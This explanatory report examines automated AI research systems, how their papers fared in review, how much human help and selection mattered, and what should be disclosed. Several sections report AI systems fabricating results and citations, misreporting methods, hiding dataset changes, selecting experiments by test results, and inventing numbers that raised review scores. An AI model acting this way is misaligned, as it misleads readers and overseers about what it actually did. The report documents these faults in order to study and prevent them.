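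The 11.4% figure is close to the 10% base rate assumed in the best-of-24 example, but it's probably too high because of these single reviews. Two out of 95, or 2.1%, may be too low, since an area chair at a real conference can accept a paper with ratings of 6, 6 and 4. The 95% confidence interval for the 2.1% figure is about 0.3% to 7.4%, much narrower than the 1% to 91% for Sakana's three submissions.

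### What was wrong with the papers

The reviewers had fewer complaints about the writing than about the research. On a scale from 1 to 4, they gave presentation an average of 2.46, soundness 2.15 and contribution 2.00. They criticised the experiments in 93% of reviews, including every review with a rating of 6. The system had often tested its idea on too few datasets to support its conclusion.

Reviewers reported integrity problems in 39 of the 140 papers (27.9%). Tang and colleagues used a language model to classify the written comments. By its classification, 21 reviews described fabricated results, 22 described methods or comparisons that didn't exist or didn't match the code, and 16 described invented or misused citations. Most of the formal reports concerned papers with low scores. Reviewers recorded an integrity problem in 43.5% of the reviews that gave a score of 0, but only 2% of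 those that gave a 6.

Such problems can be hard to spot, even in a FARS paper that was praised online. The paper studies mixture-of-experts models, which contain many smaller networks called experts and send each piece of text to only a few of them. The standard method used for comparison reserves 43 slots for each expert, and most of the slots stay empty. FARS proposed sending 16 slots first and any overflow in a second pass, and reported a large gain in speed.

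Mao (2026), in *How Is FARS, The Fully Automated Research System?*, called the paper "deceptively well-written" but couldn't see where the gain came from, because the second pass would need the other 27 slots and the two passes together would send as much as before. Mao asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to review the published code, and it concluded that the whole speed-up came from flaws in how FARS had programmed the standard method. The second pass also had only 16 slots instead of 27, so some data could be lost without warning. Mao doesn't report rerunning the experiment, but this mismatch is a serious problem by itself.

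### What if Analemma had published only the best papers?

Analemma could have announced only the papers from the batch with the best ratings. The table compares all the reviewed papers with the 16 that had an average rating of 6, and with three that Analemma submitted to arXiv, a public research archive.

| | All reviewed papers | The 16 that averaged 6 | The three sent to arXiv |
|---|---|---|---|
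| Mean rating per paper | 3.23 | 6.00 | 5.33 |
| Share of reviews giving a 6 | 17.7% | 100% | 67% |
| Papers with integrity concerns | 39 of 140 | At most 1 of 16 | 1 of 3 |

Readers who saw only the 16 papers would think that FARS reliably meets the acceptance threshold and rarely makes up results. Analemma could truthfully have said that nobody had edited a word. A new group of reviewers would probably rate the same 16 papers lower, because some of the papers had been lucky with their first reviewer.

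The three papers on arXiv each received ratings of 6, 6 and 4. Tang and colleagues don't say whether Analemma chose them for their ratings. People checked them for errors before submission but did not change the ideas, experiments or results. One reviewer had raised integrity concerns about one of the three. This selection is much less misleading than announcing the 16 would have been, because Analemma labelled the papers as AI-generated and anyone can look up the rest of the batch.

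### How unselected was the batch?

No person picked the 166 papers, but FARS had already rejected its weaker proposals before any experiments began. This is a fair test of FARS as a whole, since the filter is part of the system, but the ratings don't show how good a paper from a random FARS idea would be.

The papers' identification numbers go up to at least FA0328, almost twice the number of papers. If Analemma numbered its projects in order, at least 162 of them never became papers. These could be rejected proposals, crashed experiments or test runs, but Tang and colleagues don't say which. Many projects also fail in other systems. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, a report on LessWrong, describes four attempts at autonomous research. Three failed during implementation or evaluation, even though the researchers had chosen all four ideas carefully.

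Volunteers could avoid papers that looked bad, which may have raised the average rating. Two of the named reviewers work for Analemma and co-wrote the paper that reports the ratings. Reviewers were also told not to mark papers down for being short and to treat a well-tested failure as a real contribution, so ordinary ICLR reviewers might have been harsher.

The volunteers knew that AI had written every paper and had to look for fabrication, a check that human authors rarely face. Both may have lowered the ratings. The volunteers also used language models to help prepare 74.5% of the reviews, mostly to polish the text or summarise, and it's hard to say what effect that had. On balance, the conditions probably helped FARS, so they don't explain its low ratings.

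### AI reviewers were kinder

Tang and colleagues also had FARS's papers rated by the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI system that reads only the manuscript. It gave 165 of them an average score of 5.00, nearly two points more than the volunteers did. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* used scores from the same reviewer for the first 103 papers. About three-quarters of these scored between 5 and 6, a range the study labels "acceptable".

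That label is too generous. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran the same reviewer on 200 human-written papers from ICLR 2025. The accepted papers averaged 5.59 and the rejected ones 5.34, so a typical FARS paper scored below a typical rejected one. The gap between accepted and rejected papers was only 0.25 points, compared with 1.52 in the human reviewers' scores. An AI reviewer that barely separates good papers from bad ones isn't much use for measuring how many of a system's papers deserve acceptance.

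### Other whole batches

Zhang and colleagues also generated 117 papers of their own, for about $9 each. They gave three general-purpose coding agents short guidelines and 13 computer science topics, and had each agent write three papers per topic.

Some of the papers looked competitive when judged by the manuscripts alone. Papers by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, averaged 5.45 with the Stanford reviewer, slightly above the estimated average for human submissions to ICLR. Their average fell by 0.85 points when AI reviewers could also inspect the code and logs. Two of the researchers then checked each paper by hand. The text didn't match the experiments in 31% of Claude Code's papers, 5% of those by OpenAI's Codex and 77% of those by Moonshot's Kimi Code. In about half of all the papers, the experiments were too small to support the claims.

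Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a top conference. They weren't independent reviewers, and their checks focused on integrity rather than novelty. Still, few of the papers would probably pass review, given how often the experiments were inadequate.

Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues (2026), in *MLReplicate*, tested six research systems, including AI Scientist-v2. They turned eight award-winning papers from ICML 2025 into research tasks and gave every task to every system:

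- Of the 48 attempts, three produced no paper.
- Eight papers were shorter than the three-page minimum.
- AI reviewers accepted 10 of the remaining 37, none of them by AI Scientist-v2.
- Human experts mostly rated those 10 as rejections or borderline rejections.

People had corrected formatting, citations and figures before the review, so the papers had more help than Sakana's. The human experts saw only the papers that AI reviewers had rated well. They still reported fabricated or unsupported claims in 59% of their reviews. The systems mostly ran on GPT-4o and o3-mini, which were already old in 2026, so the results are weak evidence of what newer models can do.

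*ScientistOne* (2026) shows how counting only the best papers can double a reported success rate. The system wrote three papers for each of five tasks, and an AI reviewer accepted six of the 15, or 40%. When the researchers counted only the best paper for each task, the acceptance rate rose to four out of five, or 80%. They report both figures.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports a much smaller test, in which AI agents wrote two papers that were reviewed by researchers who had written the original human studies on those topics. On a scale from 1 to 6, one paper received a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections. The reviewers found the experiments poorly motivated, the contributions not new and the writing very hard to follow. People surveyed about the experiment had given a median estimate of a 30% chance of a weak accept or better. Two papers are too few to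 estimate a success rate.

### How fast are the systems improving?

The earliest batches scored far lower. The first AI Scientist was released in 2024, and the Stanford reviewer gave 71 of its papers an average of 2.29, with none reaching 6. Tang and colleagues used only papers written with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Sakana's team considered the system's best, so the average for all the system's papers was probably lower.

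Beel and colleagues evaluated the same system independently in 2025. According to Liu and colleagues, coding errors stopped five of its 12 experiments. Four of the seven papers it finished contained wrong or invented numbers. The system also described established techniques as new and left some sections incomplete.

Yamada and colleagues ran The AI Scientist with a range of language models and found that papers produced with newer models received higher scores from the team's Automated Reviewer. Scores also rose when the system had more computing power for its experiments.

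The Stanford reviewer's scores suggest similar progress across systems:

| Papers | Number scored | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| First AI Scientist (2024) | 71 | 2.29 |
| FARS (February 2026) | 165 | 5.00 |
| ScientistTwo (September 2026) | 86 | 5.7 |
| Human papers rejected by ICLR 2025 | 100 | 5.34 |
| Human papers accepted by ICLR 2025 | 100 | 5.59 |

These scores come from three studies, which may have used different versions of the reviewer. ScientistTwo also had an easier starting point than FARS, because each of its problems came from a published paper with working code. Nam, Pfister and colleagues report that the Stanford reviewer accepted 72.1% of ScientistTwo's 86 papers. But the system had tried 107 problems and failed to improve on the human result in 21 of them, so it produced an accepted paper for about 58% of the problems it tried.

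ScientistTwo's papers may also have fewer integrity problems. An automated audit of 50 papers found that the method described in the text matched the code in 39. After the system checked and corrected its work, the audit found a match in all 49 remaining papers and no invented references. The corrections targeted the same kinds of error that the audit checks for, so human reviewers might still find other problems.

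The newest results are mixed. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (October 2026), two AI models reviewed five papers from a system that also chose its own research questions. Gemini 4 Argon gave them an average of 5.4 out of 10 and judged all five good enough for a workshop. Muse Wonder gave them an average of 4.1 and wouldn't have accepted any for a main conference. Both found the papers mostly correct, but hard to read and not very original. Some of the papers came from runs 14 and 15, so the system may have written more than these five.

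The models behind these systems are improving quickly. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures how long a task a model can complete half the time, with length defined as the time the task takes a skilled person. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was around an hour in March 2025, when Sakana announced its workshop result, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks. At that doubling rate, the length would have grown about sixfold between the launch of FARS and METR's report.

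FARS's ratings therefore describe a system from February 2026, and the same system would probably do better with today's models. It's less clear how much better, because METR mostly tests software tasks, many of which a program can grade. FARS's reviewers mainly wanted more convincing experiments and more important findings, which are harder to grade automatically.

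## How much does human help improve a generated paper?

Human help probably improves generated papers, but it's unclear by how much. In the most detailed experiment, human guidance at six stages of the work raised the number of papers that met an acceptance threshold from two out of ten to seven out of ten. When human reviewers judged papers from an earlier system, guidance raised scores by only about half a point on a ten-point scale. Help with planning and interpreting experiments seems to matter most.

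### Seven levels of help

The AutoResearchClaw system takes a research idea through 23 stages, from searching the literature to checking the finished paper's citations. In *AutoResearchClaw*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) ran it on ten machine-learning topics at seven levels of human help. In the table, "accepted" means a score of at least 5 out of 10, not a conference decision.

| Level | Where help comes in | Valid papers | Accepted | Mean score |
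|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Auto | Nowhere | 8 of 10 | 2 | 4.03 |
| Pre-Experiment | Literature screening, hypotheses, experiment design | 8 of 10 | 3 | 4.28 |
| Post-Experiment | Analysis of results, draft, final quality check | 6 of 10 | 3 | 5.08 |
| Gate-Only | Literature screening, experiment design, final quality check | 10 of 10 | 5 | 5.03 |
| CoPilot | All six stages named above | 8 of 10 | 7 | 7.27 |
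| Thorough | Eight stages, at the boundaries between phases | 7 of 10 | 3 | 4.86 |
| Step-by-Step | All 23 stages | 10 of 10 | 5 | 5.19 |

Liu and colleagues report acceptance rates of 87.5% for CoPilot and 25% for Full-Auto, counting only runs that produced a valid paper. Over all ten topics, the rates fall to 70% and 20%. If help made no difference, CoPilot would beat Full-Auto by at least this much only about 3% of the time. But CoPilot was the best of six kinds of help, so luck may have added to its lead.

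Early help alone and late help alone each raised the number of accepted papers only from two to three. According to Liu and colleagues, early help made the experiments feasible (in one case by cutting 240 combinations of conditions to 60) but didn't keep the system's claims in line with its results. Late help corrected the claims but couldn't supply missing evidence.

On one topic, guidance fixed the experiment itself. The system had to compare methods of cross-validation, which estimate how well a model will do on new data. Without help, it tried eight methods and got identical results for all of them. An automatic check flagged the problem, but the system wrote the paper anyway, with no way to tell which method was better. In the CoPilot run, the guidance included an instruction to check that the methods gave different results. The resulting paper compared nine procedures whose results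 did differ, and it scored 8, compared with 4 for the paper written without help.

### Why the real gain may be smaller

The help in this experiment came from a script rather than live researchers, and every level received the same prepared input at the stages it covered. This makes the levels easier to compare, but a real supervisor would react to the system's work and might notice more, or give worse advice. For the cross-validation topic, the script addressed the exact fault that had ruined the unaided run. Liu and colleagues don't say whether they wrote the script before or after seeing that run fail. If they wrote it afterward, its advice would be better than most supervisors could give.

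It's also unclear who or what scored the papers. The scores of 4 and 8 came from the system's own final quality check, which is one of the six stages where CoPilot receives guidance. If the other scores also came from that check, the guidance could have raised a score without improving the paper.

Step-by-Step's low score is strange, because this level covers every stage that CoPilot does and mostly adds approvals at the others, yet its papers scored two points lower on average. Liu and colleagues think that the extra approvals "add noise without information", but it's hard to see why telling a system to carry on would lower scores so much. Their table lists six interventions for CoPilot and their text mentions 19, so CoPilot may have received more help than its description suggests. Luck could also explain part of the difference. If the two levels were equally good, CoPilot would still lead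 by a margin as wide as seven acceptances to five about a third of the time.

In a separate test on 25 topics, AI reviewers used a checklist to grade the experiments instead of the finished papers. CoPilot scored 0.648 out of 1, only 9% higher than Full-Auto's 0.596. Most of the gain came from the analysis of results, where the score rose from 0.442 to 0.523. The scores for writing the code and running it rose by 0.03 or less.

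### Made-up numbers can raise a score

AutoResearchClaw normally keeps a record of every value its experiments produce. If a number in the abstract or results doesn't match this record, the system rejects the draft. To measure the check's effect, Liu and colleagues ran the system with and without it, giving no human help in either case. They made three attempts at each topic and kept the highest-scoring paper.

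Without the check, the number of accepted papers rose from three out of ten to five. But the researchers inspected those five by hand and found that three contained values that appeared in no measurement record. That left at most two sound papers, fewer than the system had produced with the check.

The scoring of these papers evidently couldn't distinguish real results from invented ones, so a person who checks the numbers can make a paper more truthful but less likely to pass. Staff at Autoscience and Intology did such checks by hand for Carl's and Zochi's papers, which should count in the papers' favour even if it didn't improve their chances in review.

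The same test gives a rough idea of whether human help did more than extra computing time. With one attempt per topic, the unaided system had a mean score of 4.03 and two accepted papers. With the best of three attempts, it had a mean score of 5.62 and three accepted papers. CoPilot reached 7.27 and seven accepted papers with a single attempt, so guidance seems to have helped more than two extra attempts did. However, Liu and colleagues warn against comparing the two sets of runs directly, and they didn't give each level the same amount of computing.

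### Smaller gains with human reviewers

*Agent Laboratory* (January 2025) compares papers its system wrote alone with papers it wrote under human guidance, both scored by human reviewers. In autonomous mode, the system received only a research question and wrote 15 papers, which ten PhD students gave an average of 3.8 out of 10. In co-pilot mode, a researcher checked the output of each step and either approved it or asked the system to repeat the step with notes. Outside reviewers gave these papers an average of 4.38. Accepted papers at NeurIPS 2024 averaged 5.85.

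The sample was tiny. Each researcher guided two papers, and the reported averages suggest that there were only four researchers.

All the co-pilot papers came from one language model, o1-mini, so the fairest comparison is with the five autonomous papers from the same model. With human guidance, soundness improved by about 0.6 points on a four-point scale, and clarity and presentation by about 0.5 each, while ratings of significance and contribution hardly changed. Letting researchers choose the topic didn't help, since papers on their own topics averaged 4.25 and those on topics from a fixed list averaged 4.5.

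The system may also have used more computing time on the co-pilot papers, because it repeated steps when a researcher was dissatisfied. The study didn't include a version that repeated steps without a researcher's notes, so its results can't separate the effect of the notes from the effect of repeating the steps.

AutoResearchClaw's gain of more than three points is much larger than Agent Laboratory's. The newer models may be better at following advice, since some of Agent Laboratory's users had trouble getting the system to do what they wanted. The difference may also come from who judged the papers, since an AI reviewer gave Agent Laboratory's autonomous papers an average of 6.1, while human reviewers gave them 3.8.

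This is also a reason to give little weight to the report in *PaperClaw* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) that an AI judge found the system's papers strong both with and without human refinement.

### What authors declared at Agents4Science

Agents4Science, held online in October 2025, was a conference for papers with an AI system as first author. People could offer ideas, check outputs and give feedback, but the organizers wanted AI to do the coding, figures and writing. Authors had to declare how much of the work people and AI did at each of four stages, from hypothesis to writing.

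*Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025), the organisers' own analysis, reports that they received 315 submissions and rejected 62 as incomplete. Three AI reviewers scored the remaining 253, and the 79 with the best scores each went to one human expert. The organisers accepted 48 papers after considering both the AI and human reviews.

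| Declared AI share | All submissions | Accepted papers | Rejected papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 95% at every stage | 23.3% | 14.9% | about 25% |
| More than half at every stage | 56.7% | 55.3% | about 57% |

The organisers give only the first two columns, and the third is an approximate calculation from them. The conference accepted about 12% of the papers that AI had produced almost entirely and about 21% of the others. Bianchi and colleagues take this as a sign that better work tended to involve more human help.

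Human help may improve a generated paper's chance of acceptance, but the evidence is weak. Only seven of the accepted papers were almost entirely the work of AI, and a number that low would come up about one time in ten even if the AI share had no effect on acceptance. AI did more than half of the work at every stage in nearly the same share of accepted and rejected papers.

The organisers' analysis was also observational. Authors who spent more time on a paper may have had better ideas, stronger models or more computing time, and the analysis doesn't separate these from human help. Authors estimated the shares themselves, and some may have understated what they did because the conference celebrates AI authorship. AI reviewers also screened out 174 of the 253 papers before any human expert saw them.

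The declarations show that people contributed more to hypotheses and experimental design, and left more of the analysis and writing to AI. Checking the references might also have helped, since an automatic checker flagged at least one possibly invented reference in about 56% of the submissions.

### Is it the help or the computing?

*ASI-Bench* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of human help from that of computing time most clearly. The researchers gave AI agents 60 research tasks from 11 fields and varied how much of the method people explained, while keeping each task's goal, data and scoring the same. The agents didn't write papers for reviewers. Programs scored their results from 0 to 100.

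The table shows the average for 18 combinations of models and agent software, and results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at two levels of reasoning effort. Tokens are the word fragments a model processes, so the number of tokens is a rough measure of the computing used.

| What people supplied | Average score | GPT-5.6 Sol, lower effort | GPT-5.6 Sol, higher effort | Average tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
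| Method with full instructions | 50.91 | 62.75 | 71.78 | 4.4 million |
| Method without the steps | 29.10 | 42.96 | 49.57 | 6.9 million |
| Only the goal and data | 26.62 | 40.86 | 51.60 | 5.4 million |

Agents with full instructions scored almost twice as high as agents with none. They also used fewer tokens, so extra computing can't explain the gain. Most of the gain came from the detailed steps, since naming the right method added only 2.5 points on average.

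Extra computing can replace some of the human help. When GPT-5.6 Sol had no guidance on method, raising its reasoning effort added 10.7 points, about half of what full instructions added at the lower effort.

These results probably exaggerate how much a supervisor could help with a new project. Every task came with a reference solution, so the people who wrote the instructions had a procedure they knew would work, which nobody has in original research.

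More computing power may do little for a system that can't use it well. Zhang and colleagues reran eight of their 13 topics on a faster graphics processor and ruled out computing power as the bottleneck. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 budget for AI models unspent. AI reviewers had already pointed out many of the faults that human experts later criticised, but the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments, whereas a human supervisor could have told them to start again.

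### Ideas, experiments and presentation

It's uncertain how much a better idea helps. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), 43 expert researchers each carried out a randomly assigned idea, written by either an expert or a language model. According to the summary in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), reviewers gave the AI ideas 6.00 for expected effectiveness before the work began, and the human ideas 4.83. Afterwards, the AI ideas scored 4.13 and the human ideas 4.78.

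The final difference could be due to chance, so the study doesn't show that human ideas lead to better papers. But the AI ideas lost significantly more of their initial score than the human ones, so the reviewers had overrated them. People carried out all the projects in the study, so differences in an AI system's computing time didn't affect the results. Sakana's team faced the same difficulty of judging untested ideas when it chose three of 161.

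People can also influence the research idea without choosing it. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* at first restricted its system to computer science. After the researcher replaced that restriction with a sentence suggesting societal problems, 14 of the system's next 15 candidate questions were about such problems, and the topic of the chosen study changed from computer caches to pollutants in drinking water. That sentence probably had a large effect on what the system studied, although other instructions changed at the same time. The researcher didn't measure whether the papers got better.

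The evidence for help with experiments is stronger. Detailed instructions nearly doubled scores in ASI-Bench, and human reviewers rated Agent Laboratory's papers as sounder when people had guided the work. In AutoResearchClaw's test on 25 topics, the analysis of results improved most. The survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) lists deciding whether an experiment is sufficient among the judgements that current systems make badly. However, only Agent Laboratory had both live helpers and human judges, and its sample was too small to estimate the gain reliably.

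Help with presentation makes papers easier to read, but it may not get a weak paper accepted. Gaddipati and colleagues corrected formatting problems in papers by AI Scientist-v2, and AI reviewers still rejected all of them. Nobody reviewed the uncorrected versions, so it's unclear whether the corrections helped. Such corrections might determine whether a paper with sound experiments is accepted.

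None of these studies sent guided and unguided papers from the same system to reviewers at a real conference without telling them which was which. The studies also used older models than the best now available, and newer models may need less help. In ASI-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol at its higher effort setting scored about as well without guidance as the average system with full instructions, but full instructions still raised its score by 20 points.

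## What must be disclosed before an acceptance can be interpreted?

Readers can't judge a system by an accepted paper unless they know how many papers it wrote, how people chose among them, what people changed and who answered the reviewers. Sakana eventually published most of this information about its workshop experiment, but some of the best-known accounts leave it out. New conference and journal rules on AI mainly cover what AI did, not what people did.

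### How others retold the claims

In its March 2025 announcement of the "first fully AI-generated paper", Sakana AI footnoted "first" to address Autoscience's competing claim. It didn't footnote "fully", and only later in the text did it say that people had picked the papers. Similarly, *The AI Scientist-v2*, the team's technical report, refers to "three fully autonomous manuscripts" in its abstract but doesn't mention the selection until later.

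Yamada and colleagues write in their 2026 paper that the system did everything "without any human modification". The phrase does not rule out human selection, but a hurried reader could take it to mean that people did nothing. A caption also describes the generated paper as "accepted", although the team withdrew it before the organisers made a decision.

Some websites made the claim stronger. Learn Prompting's *Sakana AI's AI Scientist Creates a First-Ever Fully AI-Generated, Peer-Reviewed Publication* opens by describing a manuscript "created entirely without human intervention", which turns a claim about editing into a claim that nobody took part. Others were more careful. The Decoder's *AI generated paper passes peer review before planned withdrawal* mentions the withdrawal in its headline and explains in the text that people supplied the topic and selected the papers.

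| Account | Description of the paper | Where readers learn about the selection |
|---|---|---|
| TechCrunch, March 2025 | Passed peer review, but "a bit more nuanced than that" | Hint in the headline, explanation in the text |
| The Decoder | AI-generated, with a planned withdrawal | In the text |
| Scientific American | Written "without human involvement" | Nowhere |
| Vector Institute, July 2026 | "Fully AI-authored" | In the text |

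Scientific American notes in parentheses that people verified the results in Zochi's paper and answered the reviewers. A reader would wrongly conclude that, unlike Zochi, The AI Scientist had no human help.

Of these four, the Vector Institute describes the selection most fully. It says in its article that people can pick the most promising work at each major stage "to speed up efficiency", and that the team did so for the submitted papers. But it also says that no AI-generated paper has yet reached the standard of a main conference. ACL had accepted Zochi's paper for its main conference a year earlier, so this is true only if human help disqualifies that paper. The article doesn't mention Zochi, and readers can't tell which definition of "AI-generated" it uses. The institute is clearer about the article itself, which it labels as drafted by AI and edited by people.

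Researchers have also repeated the companies' categories. In a table in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) list AI Scientist-v2 as fully automated from hypothesis to paper, and Carl and Zochi as semi-automated. They explain that people must check the output of Carl and Zochi after the ideas, the experiments and the writing. Sakana's team filtered AI Scientist-v2's output at the same three points. The table is right about how the systems work, because AI Scientist-v2 can continue without anyone's approval, but it doesn't show how much people did for a particular accepted paper.

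### What readers can't find in the manuscript

Luo and colleagues also tested how much an outsider can learn from the manuscript alone. They gave Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist-v2 an invented task, so that the language models couldn't have seen the answers in training. The systems had to develop a method for sorting sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles". The researchers looked for four faults:

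- choosing easy benchmarks (standard test datasets) to get better results
- data leakage, or letting the test data influence the training
- misusing metrics, for example by reporting only the most flattering one
- post-hoc selection, or trying many experiments and reporting the one with the best test result

In a test of how they choose benchmarks, AI Scientist-v2 and Agent Laboratory had to pick four of 20 datasets. When AI Scientist-v2 had access to the best previous scores, 47% of its choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18% when it didn't. Agent Laboratory took the first four datasets on the list 82% of the time, however the list was ordered.

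Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist-v2 both sometimes used only part of the dataset or made up a new one, and their papers didn't always disclose this. These dataset changes contributed to the impossibly high accuracies that AI Scientist-v2 reported on noisy data. Neither system trained on the test data. Luo and colleagues found no sign that either system chose metrics to make its results look better, although Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which metric the task description listed first.

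The researchers did find post-hoc selection, which is curation by software. AI Scientist-v2 and Agent Laboratory both compare several experiments and build on the one they judge best. The researchers took sets of five experiments, ranked from best to worst, and reversed only the test results, so that the experiment that did worst during training and validation (the checks made while developing a method) had the best test result. AI Scientist-v2 never chose that experiment before the change, but chose it in 49% of 200 trials afterward. For Agent Laboratory, the figure rose from 1% to 10%.

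A test result is trustworthy only if neither people nor the system used the test data to make earlier choices. If a system picks experiments by their test results, some of its reported successes will be luck, even if no person selects anything. A company could therefore truthfully say that it submitted the only paper its system wrote, even though the paper's main result was the best of many.

Luo and colleagues then tested whether an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect the four faults when acting as an auditor. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had it. They planted the fault where it was rare or absent.

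| | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts, all four faults | 51.4% | 74.0% |
| Faulty projects caught | 47.0% | 78.3% |
| Other projects wrongly flagged | 44.3% | 30.0% |
| Correct verdicts on data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Correct verdicts on post-hoc selection | 53.5% | 70.0% |

The auditor performed at about chance level when given only the paper. The logs and code helped most with detecting data leakage, a kind of problem that the workshop reviewers couldn't see in Sakana's accepted paper.

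Even with all the records, this auditor was too unreliable to reject papers by itself. If one in ten projects had a given fault, about 77% of its warnings would be false alarms. It could still help a person decide where to look first. Newer models or human experts would probably do better, but they still couldn't detect an omitted experiment from the manuscript alone.

### Checking authors instead of papers

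Disclosure also depends on honesty, because anyone can delete a label. The science journalist Benjamin Skuse did so in a test for IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) reports in *記者用AI產出兩篇科學稿，IEEE期刊預檢發現引用問題* that Skuse produced two optics manuscripts with AI and had the journal IEEE Access screen them.

Skuse made the first manuscript with free chatbots, and it described research that nobody had done. One checking tool found 12 invented references, and another couldn't verify 24. The second manuscript came from FARS, an automated system that had actually run a computational study. Before handing it over, Skuse removed the text disclosing the system and put his own name on the manuscript.

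The journal's executive editor, Jenny Mahoney, found no invented references in the FARS manuscript. She said the journal would have rejected it anyway because it relied heavily on preprints, papers that haven't been peer reviewed. She also noticed meaningless labels and other oddities in the charts, which the checking tools had missed.

Neither manuscript reached peer review, so the test doesn't show that undisclosed AI papers get published. Mahoney had also agreed to the test in advance and may have looked more closely than usual. But she couldn't have determined who did the research from any of the problems 林 reports in the second manuscript. For example, researchers who cite too many preprints may well have done all the work themselves.

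Another approach is to question the authors. In August 2026, Nihar Shah, who co-wrote the study of hidden faults and is an editor-in-chief of the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), picked ten submissions that he was about to reject without review. He asked the authors for a conversation instead. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026) describes what happened:

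- The authors of one paper withdrew it, another author was too busy to talk, and a third didn't turn up.
- Of the seven papers whose authors Shah met, only one had authors who answered everything.
- For three papers, the authors could explain the general idea but struggled with technical details.
- The other three papers each had a single author, who couldn't answer even basic questions.

Two people who had failed to answer in the meeting later sent written replies, which a detection program classified as entirely AI-generated. Shah rejected all ten papers. Only one paper's authors had answered everything, but their paper contained a major error, and Shah allowed them to resubmit after fixing it.

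These papers were already heading for rejection, so they don't show how common such authors are. The interviews also measured understanding rather than contribution. Autoscience's staff, who checked every line of Carl's code, might have done well in such an interview even though Carl had written most of the paper. A good interview can show that someone can take responsibility for a paper, but a claim that AI produced it end to end needs evidence of who did the work.

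The interviews were also slow. Shah spent 20 to 25 hours on eight papers, or about three hours each. He and his colleagues have since developed greCAPTCHA, a program that writes questions about a paper and grades the author's answers. In a trial with 31 researchers, it distinguished people's own papers from unfamiliar ones with an AUC of 0.90. But 机器之心 reports an error rate of about 20% at best, and some participants said they couldn't answer questions about parts their co-authors had written.

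### What conferences and journals ask for

Most current rules concern the use of AI. 林 reports that IEEE Access requires authors who include AI-generated text, images or code to name the system, the sections it contributed to and how much they used it. ICLR also asks for disclosure. Yanan Sui, senior workshop chair for ICLR 2026, told Scientific American that the main conference doesn't allow purely AI-written papers, but that venues usually lack reliable tools to detect AI contributions.

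NeurIPS set a stricter rule for its 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a point of view: people had to write most of the text and could use AI only for minor tasks such as polishing. According to 机器之心, a detector still classified 273 of the 971 submissions (28.2%) as entirely AI-generated. NeurIPS acknowledged that such results depend on the detector's settings. Changing the size of the chunks in which the text was analysed reduced the share of papers with an AI score of at least 90% from 42.7% to 12.7%. Because its results vary this much with its settings, the detector can't replace a declaration by the authors.

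arXiv focuses on responsibility. It bans authors for a year if a submission contains clear evidence that they didn't check a model's output, such as an invented reference. Its chairman told authors they have "full responsibility" for what they publish, according to Semafor's *AI-generated papers flood submissions to scientific journals* (2026). This gives people a reason to check references, but it doesn't require them to report what they fixed.

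None of this would reveal much about curation. Someone could follow IEEE Access's rule by naming FARS and stating that it wrote every section, without mentioning that they had picked the manuscript from fifty. Agents4Science's declarations also allow this omission, even though they cover human work directly.

TMLR has gone furthest towards asking about the people behind a paper. Its *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026) announces that from January 2027 every author must explain in a sentence or two how the paper fits into their wider research. Some authors will also have to pass a greCAPTCHA interview before their paper goes to full review.

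TMLR will also raise its standard for publication. The editors will treat research that someone could do by giving an AI agent a few generic prompts as a class project, and will expect a publishable paper to be much more ambitious. To apply this standard, they will sometimes need to know how much a person did, because a paper that took months of guidance may look just like one that took three prompts. They can't learn this from a statement about an author's research interests.

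A company that sells an AI scientist benefits from understating the human contribution, while an author submitting to a conference that bans purely AI-written papers benefits from overstating it. The two might describe the same process quite differently, so records of that process matter as much as the declaration.

### Six things to report

To make an end-to-end claim that readers can interpret, a team should:

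1. count every idea, run and write-up, including failures
2. state the selection rules and name the selectors
3. log every human edit and instruction, and publish the unedited draft
4. say who wrote the rebuttal, and give the scores before and after it
5. fix the number of submissions and the venues in advance
6. submit a random sample or the complete batch, if the organisers agree

To tell how much selection could have helped, readers need counts that include projects that never became papers. Such projects might explain the gaps in FARS's numbering. A program can record each project at its start, so that nobody has to decide later whether a crashed run was "just a test". Since the software also selects, the team should report how many experiments the software compared within each run and whether it had access to the test results when comparing them.

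Readers can tell from the selection rules how much scientific judgement people supplied. If the team writes down its rule before seeing the output, it can't adjust the rule to fit a favourite paper. If a program selects the drafts, the team should publish the program's prompt, since the wording affects which drafts are kept.

Readers could check whether changes that a company calls "minor" really were minor if they had the unedited draft and a log of edits. The log should include the instructions people gave the AI during the research, because comparing drafts wouldn't reveal them.

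The rebuttal needs its own entry for the same reason. Readers could tell whether the rebuttal might have made a difference if they had the scores from before and after it.

Fixing the number of submissions in advance stops a team from submitting papers until one is accepted and then announcing only that one. TMLR encourages researchers in some fields to preregister their studies, which means publishing the plan before collecting the data. A company could preregister its submissions in the same way.

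Only a complete batch or a random sample can show how good the system's typical paper is. If reviewers accepted one of ten randomly chosen papers, the 95% confidence interval for the system's acceptance rate would run from about 0.3% to 45%. If they accepted three of 30, it would run from about 2% to 27%. That range is still wide, but it would rule out that most of the system's papers are good enough to be accepted.

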